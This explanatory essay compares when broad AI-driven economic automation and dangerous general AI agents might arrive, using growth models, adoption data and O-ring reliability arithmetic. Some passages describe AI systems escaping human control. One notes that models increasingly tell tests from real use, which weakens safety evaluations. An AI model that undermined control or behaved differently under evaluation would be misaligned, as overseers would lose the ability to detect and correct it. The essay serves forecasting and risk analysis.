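# Does broad economic automation arrive before or after dangerous general AI agents?

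## What is being compared, and why does the order matter?

People often conflate two possible effects of artificial intelligence (AI). It could take over a large share of paid work, with output growing much faster than usual. It could also become able to cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by acting outside anyone's control. Forecasters disagree about which would come first. Some expect years of obvious economic upheaval before any system is that dangerous, which would give governments and the public time to react. Others expect dangerous systems to arrive while growth statistics still look ordinary. The question draws partly on economics, because the answer depends on how output responds when machines take over some of the work, and partly on security, history and AI research.

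### The terms

Economists who model automation treat production as a set of tasks, which are units of work that either a person or a machine can perform, such as checking an invoice. Broad automation means that AI and machines do a large share of paid work across most sectors, in actual use and not only in tests. A supermarket that replaces its cashiers with self-checkout tills has automated one task in one trade. Automation in a town would be broad if machines also did most of the driving, bookkeeping, building work and clinic paperwork there.

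A narrow tool, such as a phone app that translates menus, does one kind of task or helps a person do it, and does not pursue goals across domains. A general agent can plan and act over long periods, in many domains, with little human direction. For example, someone might ask it to open a café and hear from it once a week while it finds premises, negotiates the lease and hires staff. Skill alone does not make a system general, so a chess program that beats every human player is still a narrow tool. The boundary is blurry, since some systems work alone for hours but only on software.

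A dangerous capability is an ability that is enough, alone or with little help, to cause a catastrophe or take control from people. A locksmith who can open every door in town has something like it on a small scale. The ability exists even if the locksmith never uses it, and burglary figures stay flat until the locksmith does.

The point of no return is the time after which people have lost most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. It can pass before the catastrophe has harmed anyone. The term comes from *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects a drawn-out period rather than a single day. It could come when developers deploy a system, when they finish training it, or years earlier, if less advanced systems have already made a catastrophe hard to prevent.

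Two other terms are common in this debate, transformative AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford University, gives Holden Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI as systems that bring on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, over a much shorter time. This defines AI by its effect, while AGI refers to how versatile a system is. Many narrow tools might together transform an economy without AGI, and a very versatile system might not transform the economy for years because hardly anyone was using it.

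### Whether general agents would be dangerous at all

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must be able to undermine human control, they must be inclined to do so, and people must have deployed them where they have the access and opportunity to do harm. Experts disagree about the risk. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

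Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position near the sceptical end in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by a group that includes Kokotajlo, disputes, among other things, that control is enough without alignment (making a system's own aims match what people intend) and that policymakers can label some risks "speculative" and then give them low priority.

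Asking which comes first assumes, for the sake of argument, that sufficiently capable agents could cause a catastrophe, and an answer would not be evidence that they could. If the sceptics are right that such agents could not, broad economic automation is the only event to forecast, so the question of order does not arise.

### Four dates

A system that can do a company's bookkeeping unaided would first exist in a laboratory. Firms would use it widely later, after someone had turned it into a product, auditors had accepted it and offices had reorganized their work around it. Its effect would appear in official statistics later still, once output per hour had risen enough for statisticians to distinguish the change from noise.

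The date on which AI can do catastrophic harm is separate from this path. Such harm may require a different ability, which a single copy running in a laboratory could have before any firm has bought the system. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, therefore has separate indicators for economic value, for abilities that affect national security and for the automation of AI research.

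A new technology can take decades to raise measured productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention (a new method), innovation (a product that uses it), adoption (one person's or firm's decision to use it) and diffusion (the spread of use through society), each with its own pace. Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos were common but had no visible effect on productivity figures. Factory owners who electrified found no large savings at first. The savings came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also brought new ways of organising, hiring and training.

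Even "wide use" of AI has no single date, because it depends on what a survey measures and how its questions are worded. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau widened its survey question from AI in producing goods or services to AI in any business function, so the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, charted the bureau's figures as two separate lines. On the wider question, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI by October 2026.

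The date when automation shows up in the statistics is just as hard to pin down. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (October 2026) showed productivity in that sector rising much faster than in the economy as a whole. For the whole economy, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, judged the effect on productivity small so far. So AI's effect may already be visible in the statistics for one industry but not in those for the country. It may never be fully visible. The Nobel laureate Michael Spence, whose views Khanna (2026) discusses in *Now you see it, now you don't*, thinks the largest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the data.

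Forecasters who seem to disagree are sometimes giving dates for different events. As Kokotajlo reports it, Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. This definition ignores delays in adoption, so it refers to something close to the laboratory date. Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires a period of fast growth before a period of much faster growth, so it refers to the statistical date. Two people using these different definitions could give dates ten years apart even if they expected exactly the same events.

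### The possible orders

Broad economic automation might arrive before dangerous general AI agents, after them, or at nearly the same time, or one might arrive without the other. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, outlines a path to each of the first two outcomes.

On the path that Forethought calls the turbocharged economy, AI systems take on larger and larger tasks and drive growth in many sectors. Large numbers of people lose their jobs while others become enormously rich. An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and capabilities grow at a runaway pace, comes only later. By then AI is a far bigger political issue than today, and different people may hold power. Regulators have had years of ordinary accidents, lawsuits and complaints to learn from. Safety researchers have been able to study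 agents of roughly human ability in daily use, and a richer society may be more willing to pay for their work.

None of this is guaranteed. Forethought also describes a scenario in which mass unemployment and new weapons leave governments in turmoil while small groups make the key decisions out of sight. The public could focus on jobs rather than catastrophe. *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) goes further and argues that the main risk is the growth itself, which could break states by compressing 5,000 years of economic history into a couple of months. If that is right, a boom would hardly serve as a warning with time to prepare, because the boom itself would do the damage.

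Dangerous agents arrive before broad automation on the path that Forethought calls a silent intelligence explosion. AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces extremely advanced agents, while governments and public opinion are still much as they are now. Regulators face the most severe form of what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they leave society exposed. Safety researchers have few real failures to learn from and must rely on laboratory tests, which have become harder to trust as models have got better at telling a test from real use. For this path, Forethought advises preparing to hand safety research to AI systems, and perhaps preparing a coordinated slowdown to lengthen the critical period.

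If broad automation and dangerous agents arrive nearly together, the length of the gap matters more than which comes first. When a legislature needs three years to write and enforce a law, six months of startling growth figures before the agents arrive would leave people about as unprepared as if there had been no warning.

One could also come without the other. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like growth without catastrophe, over decades, with familiar problems such as inequality. Even afterwards, it would be hard to tell whether the danger was never real or the precautions worked. Catastrophe would come without growth if the disaster halted the economy, or if the dangerous abilities had little commercial use. People watching economic output would then see no warning sign at any point.

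The link between growth and public awareness is weaker than these paths suggest. In July 2026 hundreds of economists signed a statement titled "We Must Act Now", which Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford helped to organise, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The measured effect of AI on national productivity was still small, so people can evidently become alarmed about AI before it has a large effect on growth figures. But the statement concerned the economy, and people who are alarmed about jobs will not necessarily become alarmed about losing control of AI.

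People disagree about how much to prepare for the silent path. One argument for concentrating on it is that few others would be paying attention in such a world, so each person's effort would count for more. Forethought finds this unconvincing because technologies rarely improve in large jumps, so systems short of AGI should already cause a good deal of change, and because safety researchers may not be well placed to help on the silent path. Forethought adds that the order may not be fixed. If the silent path is the most dangerous, speeding up other uses of AI, such as tools that help people coordinate, could make that path less likely.

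### Skills and delays

The order depends on when AI first has the skills each outcome needs, and on how long each outcome then takes to follow. Kokotajlo frames the problem this way as part of a wider case against using gross domestic product (GDP) to forecast AI.

In symbols, let *c*ₑ be the date at which AI has the skills for a large economic impact, and *d*ₑ the delay before that impact is visible. Let *c*ₓ be the date at which AI has a dangerous capability, and *d*ₓ the delay from there to the point of no return. The economy moves first when

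*c*ₑ + *d*ₑ < *c*ₓ + *d*ₓ,

or, rearranged, when *c*ₓ − *c*ₑ > *d*ₑ − *d*ₓ. The economic skills must arrive early enough to make up for any extra delay in putting them to use.

The order can depend on how long each set of skills takes to have its effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economic skills arrive in year 0 and the dangerous ones in year 4. If the economy takes ten years to respond and the point of no return follows the dangerous skills by one year, the point of no return comes in year 5 and the economy visibly changes in year 10. The point of no return comes five years earlier even though the dangerous skills arrived later. If the economy took only three years to respond, it would visibly change two years before the point of no return.

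Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects the two outcomes to arrive together has to show both that the skills are closely related and that the delays are similar. That seems right, but it is a reason to be uncertain about the order and does not by itself favour danger arriving first. He grants that the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth, or years after it.

The sceptics' central claim is that diffusion is slow, which makes *d*ₑ large in the inequality and, taken alone, makes danger first more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this conclusion because they think that risks, like benefits, arise mainly when people deploy AI and not when developers build it. If so, *d*ₓ is large as well, and institutions have time to adapt to both. Their reassurance therefore depends on this claim about where risk comes from at least as much as on the history of electricity,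 and one dangerous system inside a laboratory would be a counterexample to the claim. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still think human and organisational change sets the pace, but they now also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call for society to make resilience central to its defences.

The delays also aren't fixed, so we can't infer them directly from earlier technologies. Forethought notes that uptake can be swift once a technology passes a certain level of quality. People had to redesign factories around the dynamo, but a general agent might do part of that kind of work itself, which would shorten the economic delay. Its ability to plan and act unaided could also shorten the other delay.

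## How much does output rise when some tasks are automated?

Slow adoption is one reason capable AI might barely raise measured growth. Another is that most products require many different tasks, and even if some are automated at no cost, the rest still have to be done. Output might therefore rise only slightly even if every firm adopted a new system the day it came out. Economists can estimate this effect, but their estimates depend heavily on one quantity that is hard to measure.

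### Production as a set of tasks

*Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2024) traces the approach to a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which an economy has many product lines and can assign each one to workers or machines. It grows when inventions move product lines from workers to machines. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later added new tasks, such as the technical work that computer-assisted design made possible. In their version, automation keeps shrinking labour's share of income unless new tasks for people offset the lost ones. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a model of this family to American data going back to 1950 and uses it to simulate the effects of AI. Much of the current debate is about this paper.

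Within a single task, Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as interchangeable. The output of the task is

*Y* = *m* × *K* + *h* × *L*,

where *K* is the number of machines working on it, *L* is the number of people, and *m* and *h* are what one machine and one person produce in an hour. If a machine costs *r* an hour and a person costs *w*, the firm uses machines whenever *r*/*m* is less than *w*/*h*. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and checks 20 invoices in that time, at $1.50 each. A program that costs $6 an hour and checks only five does the job for $1.20 each, so the firm gives it the work even though it is four times slower.

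In the model, a firm automates a task when a machine costs the same as a person, so the switch itself saves nothing and doesn't raise productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine improves much faster than a person would have. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, people and machines substitute so easily within a task that a small cost advantage can move a great deal of work to machines. This may change who earns what far more than it changes total output. AI could therefore take over many tasks without raising GDP much, at least at first.

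The other half of the model combines the tasks into total output, using a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

*Y* = (α₁ *Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂ *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1)).

The weights α reflect how much each task matters, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes simple enough to work by hand:

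1/*Y* = α₁/*Y*₁ + α₂/*Y*₂ + …

A hypothetical restaurant needs only cooking and serving, weighted equally, and produces 100 meals when each runs at 100. Doubling the cooking gives 133 meals, ten times as much gives 182, and unlimited cooking gives only 200, because the waiters can't keep up. Serving has become what economists call a weak link, an essential task whose scarcity or poor quality limits total output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

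If σ were 1 or more, making even one task infinitely productive would make total output infinite. Jones and Tonetti take this as a reason to think σ must be below 1. The argument seems right for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't help decide whether σ is, say, 0.3 or 0.8.

### The gain from tasks that cost nothing

How much would output rise if machines could do some set of tasks in unlimited amounts? Let *s* be the cost share of those tasks, meaning the part of total spending that goes to them. In competitive markets *s* also equals their part of the sum inside the brackets of the production function. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative when σ is below 1, so as the output of these tasks goes to infinity, their part of the sum shrinks to zero. The other tasks have not changed, and they made up 1 − *s* of the old sum, so

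*Y*new^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − *s*) × *Y*old^((σ−1)/σ).

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) and dividing by the old output gives

*Y*new / *Y*old = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, and to all cognitive work that someone could do remotely with a computer. They take this work to be half of labour's two-thirds share of GDP, or a third of GDP.

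| Rise in output if machines do the tasks without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (*s* = 2%) | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| Cognitive work (*s* = one third) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Free and unlimited software would make the country a few percent richer at most. The gain from automating cognitive work is much less certain. At σ = 0.3, output rises by less than it would in a decade of ordinary growth at 2 percent a year, while at σ = 0.75 it more than triples.

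These figures assume infinitely productive technology, which makes them too high. But the formula also holds the rest of the economy fixed, so it leaves out anything displaced workers go on to produce. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them as well as the people already there, with no extra machines, the same production function would give a rise of about 48 percent at σ = 0.3, compared with 19 percent if they stay idle. How much AI raises GDP therefore depends a good deal on how quickly displaced workers can retrain.

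Even if nearly all tasks were automated, the remaining ones would limit output. If machines could do unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up 95 percent of costs, output at σ = 0.3 would be about 3.6 times as high. Growth would then settle to the rate at which people got better at the last 5 percent. Jones and Tonetti suggest that such tasks might include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten classroom.

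### How large is σ?

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3, based on a large literature that estimates how easily firms substitute capital for labour overall. One review argues for an average of 0.3, and more recent papers find 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates should be upper limits for σ because a firm facing higher wages can also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

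Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income paid for computers fell from around 4.3 percent at the height of the dot-com boom to 3.0 percent, because prices dropped faster than use grew. The model predicts this fall when σ is below 1 and the set of automated tasks stays fixed. But the share had risen in the late 1990s, and in the model cheaper machines lower it while automating more tasks raises it. The fall is therefore good evidence that computing became abundant relative to everything else, but weaker evidence about a technology that is still spreading into new tasks.

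Jones himself has used different values of σ within a single year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports on an essay he published that summer, which calculates that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 percent if such labour makes up half of all inputs. The formula gives that result only if σ is about 0.2. At 0.3 the gain would be 35 percent, and at 0.5 output would double. In September, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) set σ at 0.5, a value that originated in a study of just three broad groups of occupations. The paper adds that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether automating all cognitive work would raise output by about as much as a good decade of growth or transform the economy.

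### Forecasts for the next few years

Economists' disagreement about AI's short-run effect on output has mostly been about how much work AI will do. As Jones and Tonetti recount, Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the empirical choices behind that figure and estimated 0.7 points a year. After ten years, productivity would be less than 1 percent higher under the first estimate and about 7 percent higher under the second.

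The method behind such estimates adds up the cost savings on individual tasks, weighting each by its share of spending. Korinek and colleagues write the rise in productivity as roughly

labour's share of income × share of labour's tasks that AI affects × how often people actually use AI for them × saving each time.

In their middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, people use it in 40 percent of cases, and it cuts costs by about 36 percent when they do (0.45 in logarithms). With labour's share at 60 percent, productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. For small changes like this, σ doesn't affect the result, so Acemoglu's critics could accept the framework and still get an answer seven times as large by changing the inputs.

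GDP rises by more than productivity, because firms also buy more machines to do the automated work. Korinek and colleagues, whose paper comes from a research institute at the AI developer Anthropic, compare three scenarios, to which they attach no probabilities:

| Scenario for 2030 | Tasks AI affects | How often people use it | GDP, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 1.6% higher |
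| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 32% higher |

The modest scenario is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, and the substantial one is comparable to Aghion and Bunel's. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15 percent a year, even though σ is only 0.5 and the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. Very rapid growth is therefore possible despite weak links if machines take over enough tasks quickly enough. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so even the extreme one would look fairly ordinary until then.

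### Growth over the rest of the century

To look further ahead, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how automation contributed to past growth. Productivity in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. They estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87 percent of that productivity growth would have disappeared. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little, because the tasks people still do limit output. Most of the growth therefore came from automating more tasks.

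These results depend on estimates made by ChatGPT. No statistical office records which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far each was automated in different years. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic". If automation proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

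The simulations add a feedback loop. Research produces ideas, which improve machines and, much more slowly, people. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop with two rates of machine improvement. In the private-business calibration, machines keep improving at their average historical pace. In the computer-sector calibration, all machines improve relative to people by 9.5 points a year, as they have in the computer industry. For each rate, there are three possible outcomes: machines eventually do everything, people permanently keep a small set of tasks, or the human share falls towards zero without reaching it.

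At the private-business speed, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would have been without any acceleration. At the computer-sector speed, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, comes close to 10 percent by 2040 and keeps rising until income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The model stops making sense at that point because it doesn't include land or raw materials. In slides from May 2026 that share the essay's title, Jones raises the growth rate for 2040 to 13 percent.

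Jones and Tonetti regard the two speeds as extremes and expect something in between. The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the normal rate, so even its starting point differs from the present economy.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends in their model on a single number, which is approximately

(yearly improvement in people + yearly automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth rate of output,

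where the automation rate is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Above 1, growth explodes. The private-business calibration gives (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, which is just under 1, and the computer-sector one gives about 2. With σ at 0.5, the first figure would be 1.3. A modest change in σ is therefore enough to turn the cautious calibration into an explosive one, although the explosion would still be slow to build.

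In the private-business calibration, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years and then diverge. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people keep some tasks for good, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. The paths look the same at first because the remaining human tasks hold output back in every case, whether or not machines later take them over. During those decades, someone watching GDP could not tell whether machines would eventually do all human work or stop just short of it.

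In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk by the two economists, Balsinde concludes from the delay that humanity may have time to deal with inequality and even with the existential risks of AI. This is plausible for inequality, since slow economic change gives people time to adjust. For existential risk, it also depends on the assumption that dangerous systems can't exist before growth takes off. Nothing in the model supports that assumption, and Jones warns in the same slides that harms can come quickly even where benefits arrive slowly.

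### Where growth does explode

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a similar production function, also with σ below 1, but get much faster growth because they assume much faster automation. They rank tasks by complexity, interpreted as the computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle rises exponentially. If human tasks have no maximum complexity, some always remain out of reach, and in the business-as-usual scenario output grows at about the pace of the past century. If there is a maximum, as the brain's finite computing power suggests, machines eventually reach it, and Korinek and Suh model this happening in 20 years and in five. Growth then becomes about ten times as fast as in the business-as-usual scenario, especially with the five-year timeline, and wages collapse as full automation approaches.

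Growth is so fast once machines can do every task because output then depends only on how many machines there are. Firms can use part of the output to build more machines, which produce more output, without being slowed by a shortage of workers. Similar growth can begin before every task is automated, because when only a few tasks still need people, there may be more than enough workers to do them. If a long tail of difficult tasks remains, this phase can end because firms accumulate so many machines that workers become scarce again and wages recover.

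In this model, even a system able to do all human work would produce explosive growth only if nothing else held it back. If machines also automate innovation, growth can accelerate without limit. But minerals and other resources in fixed supply could limit growth, and in one extension of the model they lead to stagnation.

### The critics

The strongest disagreements are about what Jones and Tonetti put into their model. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), which discusses an earlier draft, points out that a growth economist would have recognised the model's building blocks ten years ago. Its parameters come from decades of data in which AI played almost no part, and Coey doubts that they will stay the same. New ideas in the model also improve all tasks together, whereas in practice researchers would concentrate on a task that held back the whole economy, because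 automating it would be extremely profitable. Coey would add digital workers as a separate kind of labour that grows with investment, and would let machines help people with the bottleneck tasks as well as replace them.

The blogger Bayesian Investor focuses on the speed of automation and expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI, and the slow calibration extends a trend of roughly 2 percent of remaining human tasks automated each year. The blogger expects robots to match a typical human at general physical work by around the end of this decade. After that, output would be limited by things like energy rather than by human tasks. The blogger also thinks Jones's model would produce the faster forecast under these assumptions. If so, Jones and the blogger agree about how automation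 affects growth but disagree about when robots will be good enough.

Jones and Tonetti have a partial answer on speed, since their computer-sector calibration drops the slow trend. According to the newsletter Future Economist, Jones conceded at a lecture in Berkeley that technologists had been right about AI's progress in recent years, but said they might be overlooking obstacles to its wide use. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers growth directly from test results, though it doesn't show that the obstacles will last for decades.

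Another objection is that the list of tasks is fixed, although people constantly invent new kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti avoid most of this problem by defining tasks broadly. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, so a new method counts as higher productivity at an old task. If they had instead added tasks to the list, output in the model could have fallen, because each new essential task could be another weak link. Korinek and Suh defend a fixed list by treating new occupations as combinations of older activities. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, consists of activities such as defining a goal, reading a result and deciding whether to try again. Neither defence works very well for entirely new products. Jones and Tonetti leave these for future research, having found that a more complicated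 version of their model with new goods gave many of the same predictions.

Past data are probably a better guide to σ than to the speed of automation. The speed depends on what machines can do, which AI is changing. σ describes how tasks fit together, and a hospital needs both diagnosis and nursing whoever provides them. But firms can also reorganise work to need less of whatever is scarce, as factory owners eventually did with electric motors. Over long periods, this would make the economy behave as if σ were higher than short-run estimates suggest. The critics' case for faster growth is therefore strongest over decades, because existing weak links are likely to hold back much of the gain over the next few years.

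### Working backwards from output

People who watch GDP for signs of powerful AI need to run the calculation in reverse, working out from a rise in output how many tasks machines must be doing. Suppose AI raises output by 10 percent and nothing else changes. If machines do the automated tasks without limit, those tasks account for 32 percent of spending when σ is 0.2, 20 percent when it is 0.3, 9 percent when it is 0.5 and 3 percent when it is 0.75. The same 10 percent rise could therefore come from automating one modest industry or a third of the economy.

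Very large rises in output are more informative. If automation alone tripled output, machines would have to do at least two thirds of tasks, weighted by cost, at σ = 0.5, and more than nine tenths at σ = 0.3. A rise that large would be good evidence that AI could do most kinds of work, unless σ is well above the values economists usually assume.

A small rise is much weaker evidence of what AI can do, because it also depends on how often people use AI. Under Korinek and colleagues' method, with their middle figure for the saving from each use, productivity would rise by about 1 percent if AI could do only a tenth of labour's tasks and people used it in 37 percent of cases. It would rise by the same amount if AI could do all cognitive work, which they put at 62 percent of labour's tasks, but people used it in only 6 percent of cases.

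## What changes when every step must go right?

The task model in the last section measures how much of each task gets done, but not how well. If a program drafts a thousand contracts an hour but gets one clause in twenty wrong, the contracts may be useless to a law firm. Where one mistake can spoil the whole product, better AI may add almost nothing to output for years and then add a great deal quickly. That would matter for the order of events because it would shorten the period in which economic changes could serve as a warning.

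### Kremer's O-ring theory

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded after a launch in cold weather. It had thousands of components, and the failure of one kind, rubber seals called O-rings, was enough to destroy it. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of production on this sort of accident. He was trying to explain why some countries are so much richer than others, but the model applies to any product that takes many steps. In its simplest form,

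expected output = *k*^α × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *n* × *B*,

where *n* is the number of tasks, *k* is capital (with α measuring how much it contributes), and *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital when everyone performs perfectly. Each *q* is the quality of one task, defined as the share of the product's full value that survives it on average. A *q* of 0.95 could describe someone who does the job perfectly 95 percent of the time and ruins the product otherwise. It could also describe someone who always leaves a small flaw that takes 5 percent off the price.

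Because the qualities of the tasks multiply, a few bad steps can sharply reduce output. In Kremer's example, the quality of two tasks in an economy, say machine maintenance and accounting, drops by half. Output falls by 75 percent, however many other tasks there are. In the task model with σ at 0.5 and twenty equally important tasks, halving the output of two of them would lower the total by only 9 percent.

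The models also differ in what can fix a weak link. The restaurant that ran short of waiters could have hired more. In Kremer's model, quantity can't make up for quality within a single production process, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. A firm can still run the whole process many times and throw away the failures. This exception is important for AI because extra copies of a program cost little.

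Multiplication also makes improving one step worth more when the other steps are done well. Suppose a product sells for $100 when it is perfect, and the quality of the last step rises by ten percentage points. If the other steps together preserve a fifth of the value, the improvement is worth $2. If they preserve nine tenths, it is worth $9. Kremer uses this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work with each other. It also means that a good machine is worth little to a firm whose other steps are unreliable.

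### The arithmetic of reliability

If a system gets each step right with probability *q*, and mistakes in different steps are independent, it completes *n* steps without error with probability *q*ⁿ.

| Success at each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps before the odds fall to even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | about 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 693 |

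Raising accuracy on each step from 95 to 99 percent more than doubles the success rate over twenty steps and raises it about sixtyfold over a hundred, though it looks like a modest improvement on a test of single steps. Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets a system complete jobs roughly ten times as long with the same reliability.

Whether the system is worth using depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a twenty-step job earns a firm $100 if it succeeds and costs $200 to clean up if it fails. If each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, the firm loses about $92 on the average job. At 99 percent, it makes about $45. The firm breaks even at 98 percent, so progress below that level produces no sales, and someone looking only at sales would conclude that the technology wasn't improving.

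The table assumes that steps fail independently. If one early misunderstanding tends to spoil several steps at once, failures are concentrated in fewer jobs, and more jobs succeed than the table shows. A system that detects and corrects its own mistakes also does better than these figures.

### Workers with time to spare

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. They call this the "focus" mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend more time on difficult diagnoses.

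The economics newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through the model step by step. A worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and the quality of each is *a* times the hours spent on it. If machines of quality θ take over *k* tasks, output becomes

θ^*k* × (*a* × *h*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*).

If machines take over two of a worker's four tasks, the worker can spend twice as much time on each of the other two, and output rises as long as the machines are more than half as good as the worker was. Even a mediocre machine can therefore be useful if it lets a person concentrate on the remaining tasks.

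The same formula shows why firms may adopt machines in bundles. Suppose, with invented prices, that a worker's daily output sells for $100 and a machine that does one task as well as the worker rents for $140 a day. With one machine, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three tasks, so output rises to $237. That leaves the firm $97 after rent, less than the original $100. With two machines, output rises to $400 and the firm has $120 left after rent, so it will rent either two machines or none.

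As the machines gradually improve, output can jump suddenly. At 97 percent of the worker's original quality, two machines would leave the firm with $96, so it rents none. At 98 percent, they would leave it with $104, so it rents both, and output jumps from $100 to $384. It is more believable that the firm would rent both machines or neither than that output would jump this much. The size of the jump comes largely from the assumption that doubling the time doubles the quality, without limit. A lawyer with a whole day to prepare for a meeting may do only slightly better than one with half a day.

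Pay can rise under partial automation because a worker's remaining tasks affect the value of a much larger output. Employment may still fall. As aleximas points out, a firm needs far fewer workers if each can make ten times as many calculators but customers want only a few more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual indices of AI "exposure", which add up the tasks in an occupation that AI could do, overstate how many people AI will displace.

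The worker's position changes when only one task is left, because automating that task saves the firm the whole salary. A firm that automates one task of twenty still has a salary to pay. aleximas therefore expects firms to try hardest to automate jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking. A commenter on the article concluded that jobs with many tasks would become more and more valuable and then disappear abruptly. Gans is more cautious and says only that pay becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible. Even on this cautious view, rising pay in an occupation is poor evidence that machines are far from being able to do it.

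### Chains of steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, add the order in which people do the work. A firm can give AI a single step and have someone check the result. It can also give AI several consecutive steps, which they call a chain, and have someone check only the final output. If the output is wrong, the AI tries the whole chain again. The expected human time is

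*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₘ),

where *t* is the time needed to instruct the AI and check the last step once, and *m* is the number of steps in the chain. Each added step lowers the chance of success but saves a separate check.

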